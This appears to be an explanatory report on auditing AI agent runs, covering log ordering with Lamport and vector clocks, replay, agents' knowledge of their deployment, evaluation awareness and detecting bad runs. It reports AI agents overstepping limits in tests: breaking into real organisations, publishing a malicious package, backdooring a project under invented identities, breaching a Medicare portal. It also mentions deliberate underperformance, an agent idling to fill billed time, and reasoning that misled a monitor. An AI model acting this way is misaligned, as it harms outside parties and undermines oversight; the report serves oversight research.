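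The proof of the model's output does not check whether the prompt was correct. If compaction had removed the spending limit, or a web page had added a hidden instruction, the proof would still correctly show what the model wrote in response. Attestation identifies the harness by its hash, so it would not detect a fault that makes the harness pay twice. Only the supplier's check of the signed limit would have stopped the order, provided the supplier carried it out.

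The proofs do let the company stop looking for a forged reply or a substituted model. The company should next check whether the 500-dollar limit was still in the model's context when the model accepted the contract.

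## How are records from many machines put in order?

To judge the 740-dollar order, the company needs to know what had already happened when the sub-agent placed it. The evidence is in logs in Ireland, the United States and Singapore, and each machine takes its timestamps from its own clock. These clocks never agree exactly. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) gives the error of a typical crystal-controlled clock as about a millionth of the time that passes. That is about 86 milliseconds a day, so an uncorrected clock can be wrong by 400 milliseconds in under five days.

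Suppose the sandbox's clock is 400 milliseconds slow. The Irish server delegates the job at 10:00:00.200. The sub-agent places the order 100 milliseconds later, but the sandbox stamps it 09:59:59.900. The supplier stamps its receipt 10:00:00.350. An auditor who sorts the records by time gets this sequence:

1. The sub-agent places the order (09:59:59.900).
2. The Irish agent delegates the job (10:00:00.200).
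3. The supplier receives the order (10:00:00.350).

In this version, the sub-agent bought the licence before anyone asked it to. The auditor might conclude that it acted without authority, or waste time looking for another agent that gave it the job.

The contradiction does help show how large the clock error is. The sub-agent can't have acted on the delegation before the Irish agent sent it, so the sandbox's clock must be at least 300 milliseconds behind the Irish one. The order can't have arrived before it left, so the sandbox's clock is at most 450 milliseconds behind the supplier's. Singapore is about 13,000 kilometres from the nearest part of the US mainland, and light takes about 65 milliseconds to travel that far in optical fibre, which lowers the maximum to 385 milliseconds. If the sandbox's clock is 400 milliseconds slow, the supplier's must be at least 15 milliseconds slow.

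### Lamport's happened-before relation

Lamport's solution is to define the order of events without using clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in three cases:

1. Both occurred in the same process (a running program), and *a* came first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

In the purchasing case, the delegation happened before its arrival in the sandbox, the arrival happened before the order, and the order happened before the supplier's receipt. So the delegation happened before the receipt, even though the Irish server never contacted the supplier.

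If there is no chain in either direction, Lamport calls the two events concurrent, even if they happened an hour apart. The word means only that neither could have influenced the other through the messages in the system.

Computers can keep track of this order with simple counters. Each machine adds one to its counter for every event and attaches the current value to every message it sends. A machine that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the message's. If all three counters start at zero, the result is:

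| Event | Clock time | Calculation | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish agent delegates the job | 10:00:00.200 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Sandbox receives the job | Not logged | max(0, 1) + 1 | 2 |
| Sub-agent sends the order | 09:59:59.900 | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| Supplier receives the order | 10:00:00.350 | max(0, 3) + 1 | 4 |

Sorting by counter puts the delegation first, however wrong the clocks are.

If *a* happened before *b*, then *a* has the lower counter, but the auditor can't infer from a lower counter that *a* happened before *b*. Suppose a manager raises the limit to 800 dollars on the Irish server just after the delegation. That event gets counter 2 and the order has counter 3, so it looks as if the sub-agent had permission to spend more, even though no message about the new limit ever reached the sandbox.

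Lamport also shows how to sort all events into a single list by breaking ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes. This is useful when computers need to agree on an order but any order will do, for example when they take turns with a shared printer. The list is evidence of which of two events in different processes came first only if a message or chain of messages links them.

### Vector clocks and trace identifiers

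Vector clocks, which Fidge and Mattern invented independently in 1988–89, solve the problem of the manager's approval. Each machine keeps a list with one counter for every machine and sends the list with each message. The receiving machine compares that list with its own, keeps the larger value for each entry, and then adds one to its own counter.

| Event | Ireland | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
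| Irish agent delegates the job | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager raises the limit | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sandbox receives the job | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sub-agent sends the order | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Supplier receives the order | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One list counts as smaller than another if none of its numbers is larger and at least one is smaller. As *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026) notes, *a* happened before *b* exactly when *a* has the smaller list, so the auditor can use the lists to tell whether one event happened before another. The delegation (1, 0, 0) happened before the order (1, 2, 0). The manager's approval (2, 0, 0) has a larger Irish number than the order and a smaller American one, so the two are concurrent. The sub-agent therefore placed the order without having received the new limit. The manager may still have approved the limit a few milliseconds before the order, which could matter under the company's rules,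 but the auditor can't tell from the counters.

Vector clocks grow with the number of participants, so with a thousand agents, every message would carry a thousand numbers. Despite this drawback, *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) puts them on all messages between agents. A program can then check rules during the run, using only events that could already have influenced the agent concerned.

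Most current systems rely on trace identifiers instead. The Irish harness sends the job with identifiers for the trace and the delegating step, and the sandbox stores both identifiers with its own records. The auditor can then follow the order back to the delegation without using timestamps. But a trace mainly links each step to the one that called it. If the Irish agent starts two sub-agents, the trace shows that both began after the delegation, but it won't normally show that one later read a file the other had written.

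Counters and identifiers are also reliable only if the machines report them correctly. An intruder in the sandbox could attach an old counter to the order or link it to a different job.

### How to fix a latest and an earliest time

A trusted timestamp can show that a record existed by a certain time, even if the operator's clock is wrong or the operator is dishonest. *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes the usual procedure. The operator sends the hash of a log entry to a time-stamping authority, an outside service with a reliable clock. The authority, which never sees the entry itself, adds the time, signs the result and returns it as a token. If the token gives 10:00:05 with an accuracy of one second, the entry existed by 10:00:06.

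The token doesn't show when the action took place. An employee could invent an entry on Friday about an order on Tuesday and get a valid timestamp for Friday. An auditor also can't always put two tokens in order. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its own tokens, their times have to differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. Two tokens 150 milliseconds apart can be ordered if each is accurate to 50 milliseconds, but not if each is accurate to only 100.

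To fix an earliest time, the record has to include something nobody could have known before that time, like the day's newspaper in a photograph. An auditor could publish a large random number at 10:00:00, and the sandbox could include it in the entry for the order. Together with the timestamp, this shows that the sandbox wrote the entry between 10:00:00 and 10:00:06. Adams and colleagues use the same method in their procedure. The company can include a random number in its request and must reject any reply that lacks it, so nobody can pass off an old token as a new one.

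These limits still apply to the entry, not the order, because the sandbox could have written the entry long after the purchase. To establish the earliest time the purchase could have happened, the order must include the number and the supplier's signed receipt must repeat it. The supplier can't have signed that receipt before the number existed.

The hash of the delegation can replace the auditor's number. An order that includes this hash must have come after the delegation, even if every clock was wrong and an intruder controlled the sandbox. The delegation must contain something unpredictable, such as a random number, or the intruder could guess its text and compute the hash in advance.

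### Actions that no message links

Some actions can't be put in order. For example, the Irish agent might start two sub-agents with a shared limit of 500 dollars. One spends 300 dollars at a supplier in Singapore, and the other spends 280 dollars at a supplier in Germany. Both purchases came after the delegation, but the sub-agents exchanged no messages, so the purchases are concurrent and there is no order to determine which one exceeded the limit.

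Timestamps can show which of two events came first if the gap between them is large enough. If one sub-agent placed an order at ten and the other at noon, a clock error of 400 milliseconds makes no difference. If their timestamps are 200 milliseconds apart and either clock may be 400 milliseconds wrong, the auditor can't tell which order came first. The auditor can be certain only if the latest possible time for one order is before the earliest possible time for the other. When times are missing, investigators may have to estimate them from other evidence, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face.

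Sometimes a message links two actions but travels outside the recorded system. Lamport gives the example of someone who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The computers may put the friend's request first because they have no record of the call. Agents could create the same problem if one writes to a web page, another reads it, and the site keeps no record of visits. Lamport suggests either having the caller pass on the first request's timestamp, so that the friend's computer assigns a later one, or synchronising the clocks closely enough that no message appears to arrive before it was sent.

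For a shared spending limit, the company can avoid the problem by sending all orders through its own purchasing service, which numbers them as they arrive.

### Replay as a test of the reconstruction

After putting the records in order, the company can test that order by replay. It gives the harness the recorded inputs, model replies and tool results in that order and checks whether the harness produces the same requests as before. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) warns in *NovaFabric* that many people instead use "replay" to mean running the agent again with a live model.

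According to Thinking Machines Lab, a research company quoted by Willison (2025), a live model may give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, mainly because the number of requests the server processes together keeps changing. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that some of the newest models may not accept a temperature setting at all. A model on Shah's own machine gave identical outputs for the same input when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

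An agent may reach the same decision through different steps. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 data problems. It made the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On one problem, every run quarantined a record with a negative price, but only one run also called a tool to alert a person. So if the company reruns the purchasing agent and it buys the support contract again, that is weak evidence about the steps it took the first time. A different result wouldn't show that the log is false.

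Replay from stored replies avoids this problem. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, replayed six recorded failures 20 times each and got identical runs without calling a model. The runs were simple, with three steps each and a simulated model. Their program, Chronicle, can also rerun one part with new code and take the rest from the record. In one of the failures, a trading tool sold about $190,000 of shares when the request was for about $1,000. When they replayed the run with a limit added to the tool, the limit blocked the sale. The company could use the same method to test whether a price check would have stopped its $740 order.

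Chronicle is less suited to testing the order of events. It checks how often each kind of step occurs, so a replay with two different steps swapped can pass. Chawla and Koul say a hash over the sequence of steps would detect the swap, but the version they tested doesn't have one. Chronicle also doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel.

Other systems have trouble replaying tool calls. NovaFabric needed no live model in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten runs with tools finished, because it didn't replace the tools' responses with stored ones. Running a real tool during a replay is also dangerous, since the company could buy the licence again. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by restoring old tool results from the log without running the tools. Its program can return the agent's files to an earlier state, but it can't undo a request that has already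 reached an outside service.

A replay can also match the record and still differ from the original run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the saved code of 71 failed agent runs in a test environment with simulated apps, without calling a model, and compared the printed output, the database changes and the test result. With their best reconstruction of the original settings, 42 runs matched. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the difference was harmless. The text about when a login expired had kept 25 runs from matching, but 24 of these still ended with the right databases and test result.

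One run passed every check under both methods, but the two copies still differed. Liu and Lu had each copy log out and then try to change a playlist with a token (a temporary password) from an earlier login. One copy made the change and the other refused it. The constant resets had given all 20 logins the same token, so logging out also cancelled the token from the earlier login. The comparison had covered only the first token because the agent's code printed no others. A matching replay is therefore not enough for an auditor who wants to test what an agent could have done next.

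Replay also can't recover events that nobody recorded. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes its replay as a test of internal consistency, with no claim about the outside world. If the sub-agent placed another order through a script that the harness didn't log, the replay will omit that order without raising an error.

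## What can an agent know about its own deployment?

The company can use logs from several machines to establish that the order left an American sandbox at ten in the morning and reached a live supplier. The sub-agent that placed the order may have known none of this. An agent's deployment context includes the date, the machine, the model version, the principal and whether the run is a test or real use. The model can't have learned most of these facts in training, because they differ from one run to the next. An auditor has to know which of them the agent had, because ordering from a supplier that the prompt described as a simulation is a different mistake from ordering from one that the prompt described as real.

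### Where each fact comes from

An agent's context may state a fact about its deployment, such as the date. The model can also infer the fact from its training and from clues in the context, or the agent can call a tool, such as a command that reads the machine's clock. Other people control the prompt and the tools, and an inference can be wrong if the clues are poor.

| Fact | How the agent might learn it | How that can fail |
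|---|---|---|
| Date | A line in the prompt, the machine's clock | The line dates from the start of a three-day run, or the clock is wrong |
| Time spent so far | Timestamps on tool results, the clock | The harness adds no timestamps, or compaction removes them |
| Model version | The prompt, training | The vendor switches models and keeps the old prompt |
| Host | The machine's name, a website that reports the sender's address | The name is uninformative, or a relay in another country sends the request |
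| Principal | The prompt, the account in use | Several people share the account, or a web page contains a fake instruction |
| Test or real use | The prompt, signs such as placeholder names | The prompt is silent or false, or a real system looks artificial |

Even a correct date can mislead a model, because its training ended months before anyone used it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 found machines whose calendars correctly gave the year as 2026. The model's reasoning treated the date as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

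Models have even less information about duration. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model observes tokens, not elapsed time. While it writes, it could in theory estimate the time from the number of tokens, if it knew its own speed. But *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model receives nothing between messages, so an agent that waits all weekend for an approval may continue on Monday with Friday's price. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests whether agents call a tool again when their information has become old. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that agents keep failing this test even when they have timestamps.

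Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on tasks for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and timed them with a timer that the agents couldn't see or change. GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.77 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 2.86. All three could check a clock, so these figures don't measure an unaided sense of time. In another experiment, agents estimated how long a finished run had taken. When the researchers removed the time cues, the typical error grew about fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. The increase came mostly from short questions that the agents had stretched to fill the requested time.

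An agent that runs for the requested time may not have spent all of it working. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to wait. A company billed for an hour of an agent's work needs the transcript as well as the timer to check how the agent spent that hour.

### Checking a signed statement through the harness

Suppose the company signs a statement for the sub-agent that this run is live, orders cost real money, and the limit is 500 dollars. Checking the signature takes a long series of exact calculations with very large numbers, so in practice the model would use the harness to run a checking program, and the harness would return "valid" or "invalid". A harness built to deceive the model could forge the statement and return "valid". It could also supply a false public key. Developers could train the model to remember the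 right key, but the result of the check would still come from the harness. Remote attestation has the same weakness if the agent has to check it through the harness.

The signature does help against anyone who doesn't control the harness. If the sub-agent reads on a web page that this supplier is only a simulation, the missing signature is a good reason to ignore the claim. An auditor can check the same signature on a separate computer without trusting the harness.

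An internal research model at Anthropic tested whether it had reached the real internet by comparing the fingerprint of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites, with the published one. The two matched exactly, but the model still concluded that it was in a replica of the internet. The match didn't prove that the connection was real, because whoever controls a machine can in principle fake what its programs report. However, a replica of the whole internet would have taken far more work to set up than an open connection, which is what the model actually had.

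### Lewis's two gods and copies of one model

An agent with a true and complete description of every run might still not know which run is its own. Perry (1979) describes a human version of this difficulty in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped looking only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

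Perry argues that no name or description can replace the word "I". Believing "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which still contains "I". The word "now" can't be replaced either. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may sit in his office at noon until he realises that it starts now. Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs".

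Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extends the argument to two gods who know every true proposition. He treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds where it is true, so the gods know every true proposition because they know exactly which world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, although there was no true proposition left for him to learn.

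Lewis concludes that some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions. In his account, believing something means ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. This includes ordinary beliefs. Someone who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to themselves the property of living in a world where it does. Perry instead distinguishes what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it, so two people can believe the same thing in different ways.

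Some philosophers doubt that there is a special problem here. *Demystifying the Myth* (De Ponte, 2022) quotes Cappelen and Dever, who deny that essential indexicals exist. *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* (Ninan) says the received view is that there is a problem, but adds that the literature has not been clear about what it is. *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Perry, 2022) explains what Perry had meant in his earlier work.

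Copies of one model that are given the same context can't work out from it which copy they are. This weaker point is enough here, and it holds whoever is right and whether or not models have beliefs. Suppose an operator starts two copies with exactly the same context, including a register that lists run A as a test in Dublin and run B as live in Virginia. Both copies do the same calculation, so they are equally likely to answer "I am run B", which is true of only one of them. If the operator starts 100 such copies and 90 are tests, no way of answering whether they are tests can be right more than 90% of the time on average, however long the copies reason.

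An operator could tell the agent which run it is by adding the line "You are run B" to that run's context. Lewis discusses an amnesiac, Lingens, who is lost in a library and reads everything about it, as well as his own biography, without finding out where he is. Lewis remarks that the library has no maps with a dot marked "location of this map". The operator's line would give the agent the kind of information that such a dot would give Lingens.

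Real agents are seldom in the position of the two gods, because their contexts soon differ. If the register includes order numbers, the sub-agent can find its own entry by looking for the order number that appears in its tool results. Lingens could find his place in a similar way, by matching what he sees around him to what he has read. When an agent lacks a fact, it is usually because nobody put it in the context or somebody put in something false.

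### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. An early sign came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus remarked during a search task that somebody might have inserted an odd sentence to test whether it was paying attention. The Situational Awareness Dataset, from the same year, tested several kinds of self-knowledge. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), one subset covered the recognition of evaluations but used only short excerpts. In 2025 Needham and colleagues built a larger test from 1,000 transcripts.

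Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated this work in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked up to five questions about whether it came from an evaluation. A transcript's score was the share of answers in favour of "evaluation". The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

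The result depends partly on which model wrote the transcripts. Li and colleagues found that this accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts. Every model they tested rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The models were therefore responding in part to a style of writing, which is weak evidence about an agent's own situation. The main results partly correct for this.

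They also measured what a model can do when asked, which differs from what an agent considers on its own while it works. A model may distinguish evaluation from deployment without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it tested, a simple classifier could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using the models' internal activations.

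An AUROC of 0.89 would be a poor basis for action in ordinary use, where tests are presumably rare. Suppose an agent flags 80% of tests and 20% of real runs as tests, and one run in a hundred is a test. In 10,000 runs, it flags 80 tests and 1,980 real runs, so 96% of its flags are wrong. Anthropic suspects that training adds to the problem. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may tend to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

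### What four Claude models took the internet to be

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the models could access the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

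Anthropic found the cases by searching its own transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third. The search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other case of similar severity.

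The models' reasoning described their situations differently:

| Model | What it took its targets to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and continued until it lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software |
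| Internal research model | Parts of a replica, including other competitors' targets | Broke into one system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | Took over a third party's machine after it had tried and failed to abort the task |

In July Anthropic wrote that the false prompts had led the models to believe, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were simulated. In September it withdrew part of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased and their actions as reckless.

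The evidence against the first account is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed each tool result from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. So the information was in the context, and the model could recognise it when shown each result alone. The gap was smaller for the research model, at 66% against 31%, during the period when it was testing whether the internet was real.

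The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to upload the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. About 180 actions later, only around 15% did. When the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share rose from 13% to 27%. These answers are self-reports too, and Anthropic warns that they changed with the question's wording. Anthropic also tried to read the model's internal values and found weak signs of unstated doubt, but considers them inconclusive. It is fairly well established that Mythos 5 misread the evidence, but it is still unclear whether it "knew" that the internet was real.

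### Whether to tell the agent that it is in a test

The incidents seem to be a strong reason to tell agents the truth about their situation. When the researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with an added line stating that a host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Hints were much less effective. When signs of a real system were added just before the model committed to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, much as before.

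Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so further proof of that changed almost nothing. But a banner on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The timing of such a message also matters. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A warning in the first line of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect.

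The argument against disclosure is that an agent may act differently if it knows it is being tested. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because somebody is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose or cheat. Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents shows how a model may behave badly when itSees no real consequences. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did this only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake. If the testers had announced the simulation, these rates might well have been higher, and it would be hard to know what they meant for real use.

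A tester can avoid part of this conflict by withholding a run's purpose while saying nothing false about its limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox accidentally allows access, the first wording still applies, but the second is false and gives the agent a reason to treat whatever it finds as fake. Testers must also verify that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation.

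This doesn't work when a tester wants to know whether an agent would respect a boundary that nobody has mentioned, because mentioning it ruins the test. In that case, only the sandbox and live monitoring protect outsiders, and the tester shouldn't count on the agent to notice that something is real.

### Separate records of the context and the facts

To judge what an agent did, a verifier needs a record of what its context contained and another of what was true at the time. Suppose the company compiles both for the sub-agent's order and finds the following:

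| Fact | In the sub-agent's context | True at the time | Who can confirm the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Monday, from the start of the run | Wednesday | The supplier, or a time-stamping authority |
| Model | The version named in the prompt | A newer version | The model provider |
| Host | "Company server" | A sandbox in the United States | The cloud host |
| Spending limit | None, after compaction | 500 dollars | The manager who signed the delegation |
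| Test or real use | "Test account" | A live account | The supplier and the bank |

Whoever configured the compaction has to explain the missing limit, and whoever wrote "test account" has to explain the false description. The auditor should still check the tool results for clear signs that the account was live, such as a payment confirmation. If the agent's context had contained the correct limit and description, missing information would not excuse the order.

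The first record has to cover every step, not just the opening prompt, and include the summaries that compaction produces. In the Mythos 5 run, the share of answers that acknowledged real effects fell to nearly zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second. The second record has to come from sources outside the context, such as a network log. In the Anthropic tests, an auditor who took the facts from the prompt would have written "no internet access" in both columns.

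An agent's own view of its situation can mislead a reviewer who reads it first. Anthropic ran one of its language-model-based monitoring programs over the Mythos 5 transcript. The program flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the program flagged about 50%.

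## How does a principal learn that there is something to investigate?

The company in the purchasing case began to investigate because a charge on its bank statement looked wrong. Most of what an agent does never appears on a bank statement. If the sub-agent had copied a file from the supplier's server instead, several logs might have recorded it, but the company might never have opened them.

A principal can learn of a bad run in four ways. A monitor can raise an alarm while the agent works, a reviewer can come across the run in a random sample, somebody can search the stored runs later, or an outsider affected by the agent can complain.

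| Route | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | A program that recognises trouble, and somebody on duty who can stop the run | Actions outside the monitor's view, or that look harmless one at a time |
| Random sampling | Stored transcripts and reviewers' time | Nearly all rare events |
| Later search | Stored runs, computing power and an idea of what to look for | Runs that nobody stored, and kinds of trouble that nobody thought of |
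| Notice from an outsider | An outsider who notices the harm, knows whom to tell and gets an answer | Harm that the outsider overlooks or can't trace |

Like an alarm, a complaint can arrive while the agent is still running, in time for the principal to stop it.

### What a 1% sample catches

Suppose the company's agents complete 10,000 runs a month and an employee reads 100 of them, chosen at random. If one run in that month was bad, the employee has a 1% chance of picking it. If *k* runs were bad, the chance of picking at least one is about

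1 − 0.99ᵏ

With 70 bad runs, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. It reaches 95% at about 300 bad runs.

These figures hold only if the employee recognises every bad run on reading it. If the employee overlooks one in five, the chance with 70 bad runs drops to about 43%.

A clean sample can also miss many bad runs. If all 100 transcripts look fine, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the month's 10,000 runs were bad, but that could still mean nearly 300 bad runs. Sampling is good for estimating the rate of a frequent fault, such as a tool that gets every tenth price wrong. To catch rare and serious events, the company would do better to read every run with an order above 500 dollars and sample the rest.

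### About a hundred false alarms for each true one

A monitor can check every run, which removes the problem of picking the right one. Suppose that 1 run in 100,000 is bad, and that the monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. In ten million runs, the result would be:

| | Bad runs | Good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | About 9,990,000 |
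| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

That is about 111 false alarms for each true one. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the company pays for almost 1,700 hours of work to find 90 bad runs and still misses ten.

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would hardly help, since there would still be 100 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.01% instead would leave 11 false alarms for each true one. In practice, a monitor that flags less usually misses more.

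The company could also apply a second check to the runs the first one flags. If the second check dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true alarms, a person has to look at about 181 runs, of which 81 are bad. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how common bad runs are. In the British tests described below, 10 of 122 runs were bad. The same monitor would be expected to catch nine of them and would probably raise no false alarms. So a monitor that works well in such an experiment may be almost unusable on ordinary customer traffic, where bad runs are rarer.

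Somebody also has to understand what an alarm means. OpenAI had signs of trouble before the July attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes the company as saying that these signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

### The British tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned of its own incident from a network alert. It had been testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for practising break-ins. The agents had open internet access by design, and the model providers' safety filters were off so that AISI could measure what the models could do without them. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), dates the unsanctioned activity to 25 to 28 July.

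AISI reports that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the alert was about a connection to Tor, an anonymising network. AISI stopped the running tests and isolated the affected machines within about an hour.

That hour began with the alert, about three days after the activity started. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real software project. Stopping it at the first step would have prevented most of that activity.

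AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI warns against treating these as 19 independent breaches, since most belonged to a few connected series of actions, mainly by one Mythos 5 agent. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

A random sample might well have worked here. A reviewer who read 12 of the 122 transcripts would have had about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of the ten bad runs. But the reviewer would have had to read them before 28 July to find the problem sooner than the network alert did.

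A bystander on GitHub, the website that hosts the project, noticed the attempt and publicly warned that the code was malicious, and the project's maintainer rejected it. The warning protected the project, but it isn't what alerted AISI. The agent was using invented identities, so the bystander presumably had no way to know that the code came from a government test or whom to contact.

Attribution was much easier for AISI than for the bystander because AISI had started all the runs and had their transcripts. It published the count by model in early August, about a week after the alert. It also told the affected users and businesses, according to Information Security Buzz, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

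The alert came from network traffic, although the transcripts contained far more detail about what the agents were doing. AISI then scanned about 40,000 transcripts from earlier tests and planned to add real-time monitoring to future tests. By October, AISI (2026) had reported extensive work on its monitoring and sandboxes.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, learned from OpenAI that an agent had broken into its statistics portal. It hadn't noticed the break-in itself.

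The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI was training and testing internally. Its task was to find how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model struggled to find the figure, found a way into the non-public part of the portal, ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

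OpenAI discovered this while investigating another incident, the attack on Hugging Face. After that attack, it searched its earlier training and evaluation runs for other organisations that its agents might have affected. Most of the times below come from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) summarises these messages.

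| Event | Australian time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | |
| OpenAI has documented the access internally | By 12 August | At most 55 days after the access |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | At least 28 days after OpenAI's internal record |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | About 36 hours after the email |
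| The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 15 September | Five days after the email |
| The Prime Minister's office hears of it | About 19 September | Nine days after the email |

Reports usually date the access to 18 June, which was the date in the United States. The 84 days in the Tom's Hardware headline *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* run from that US date to the Australian date of the email. The actual interval was just under 83 days.

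Identifying whose agent was responsible did not add to the delay, because OpenAI found the access in the records of its own runs and told Services Australia whose agent it was in its email. If the agency had discovered the intrusion itself, it would have had to work this out from whatever its server had recorded about the visitor.

The email went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day and which also attracted hoaxes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. The government was not formally told about the breach at that time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory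 AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

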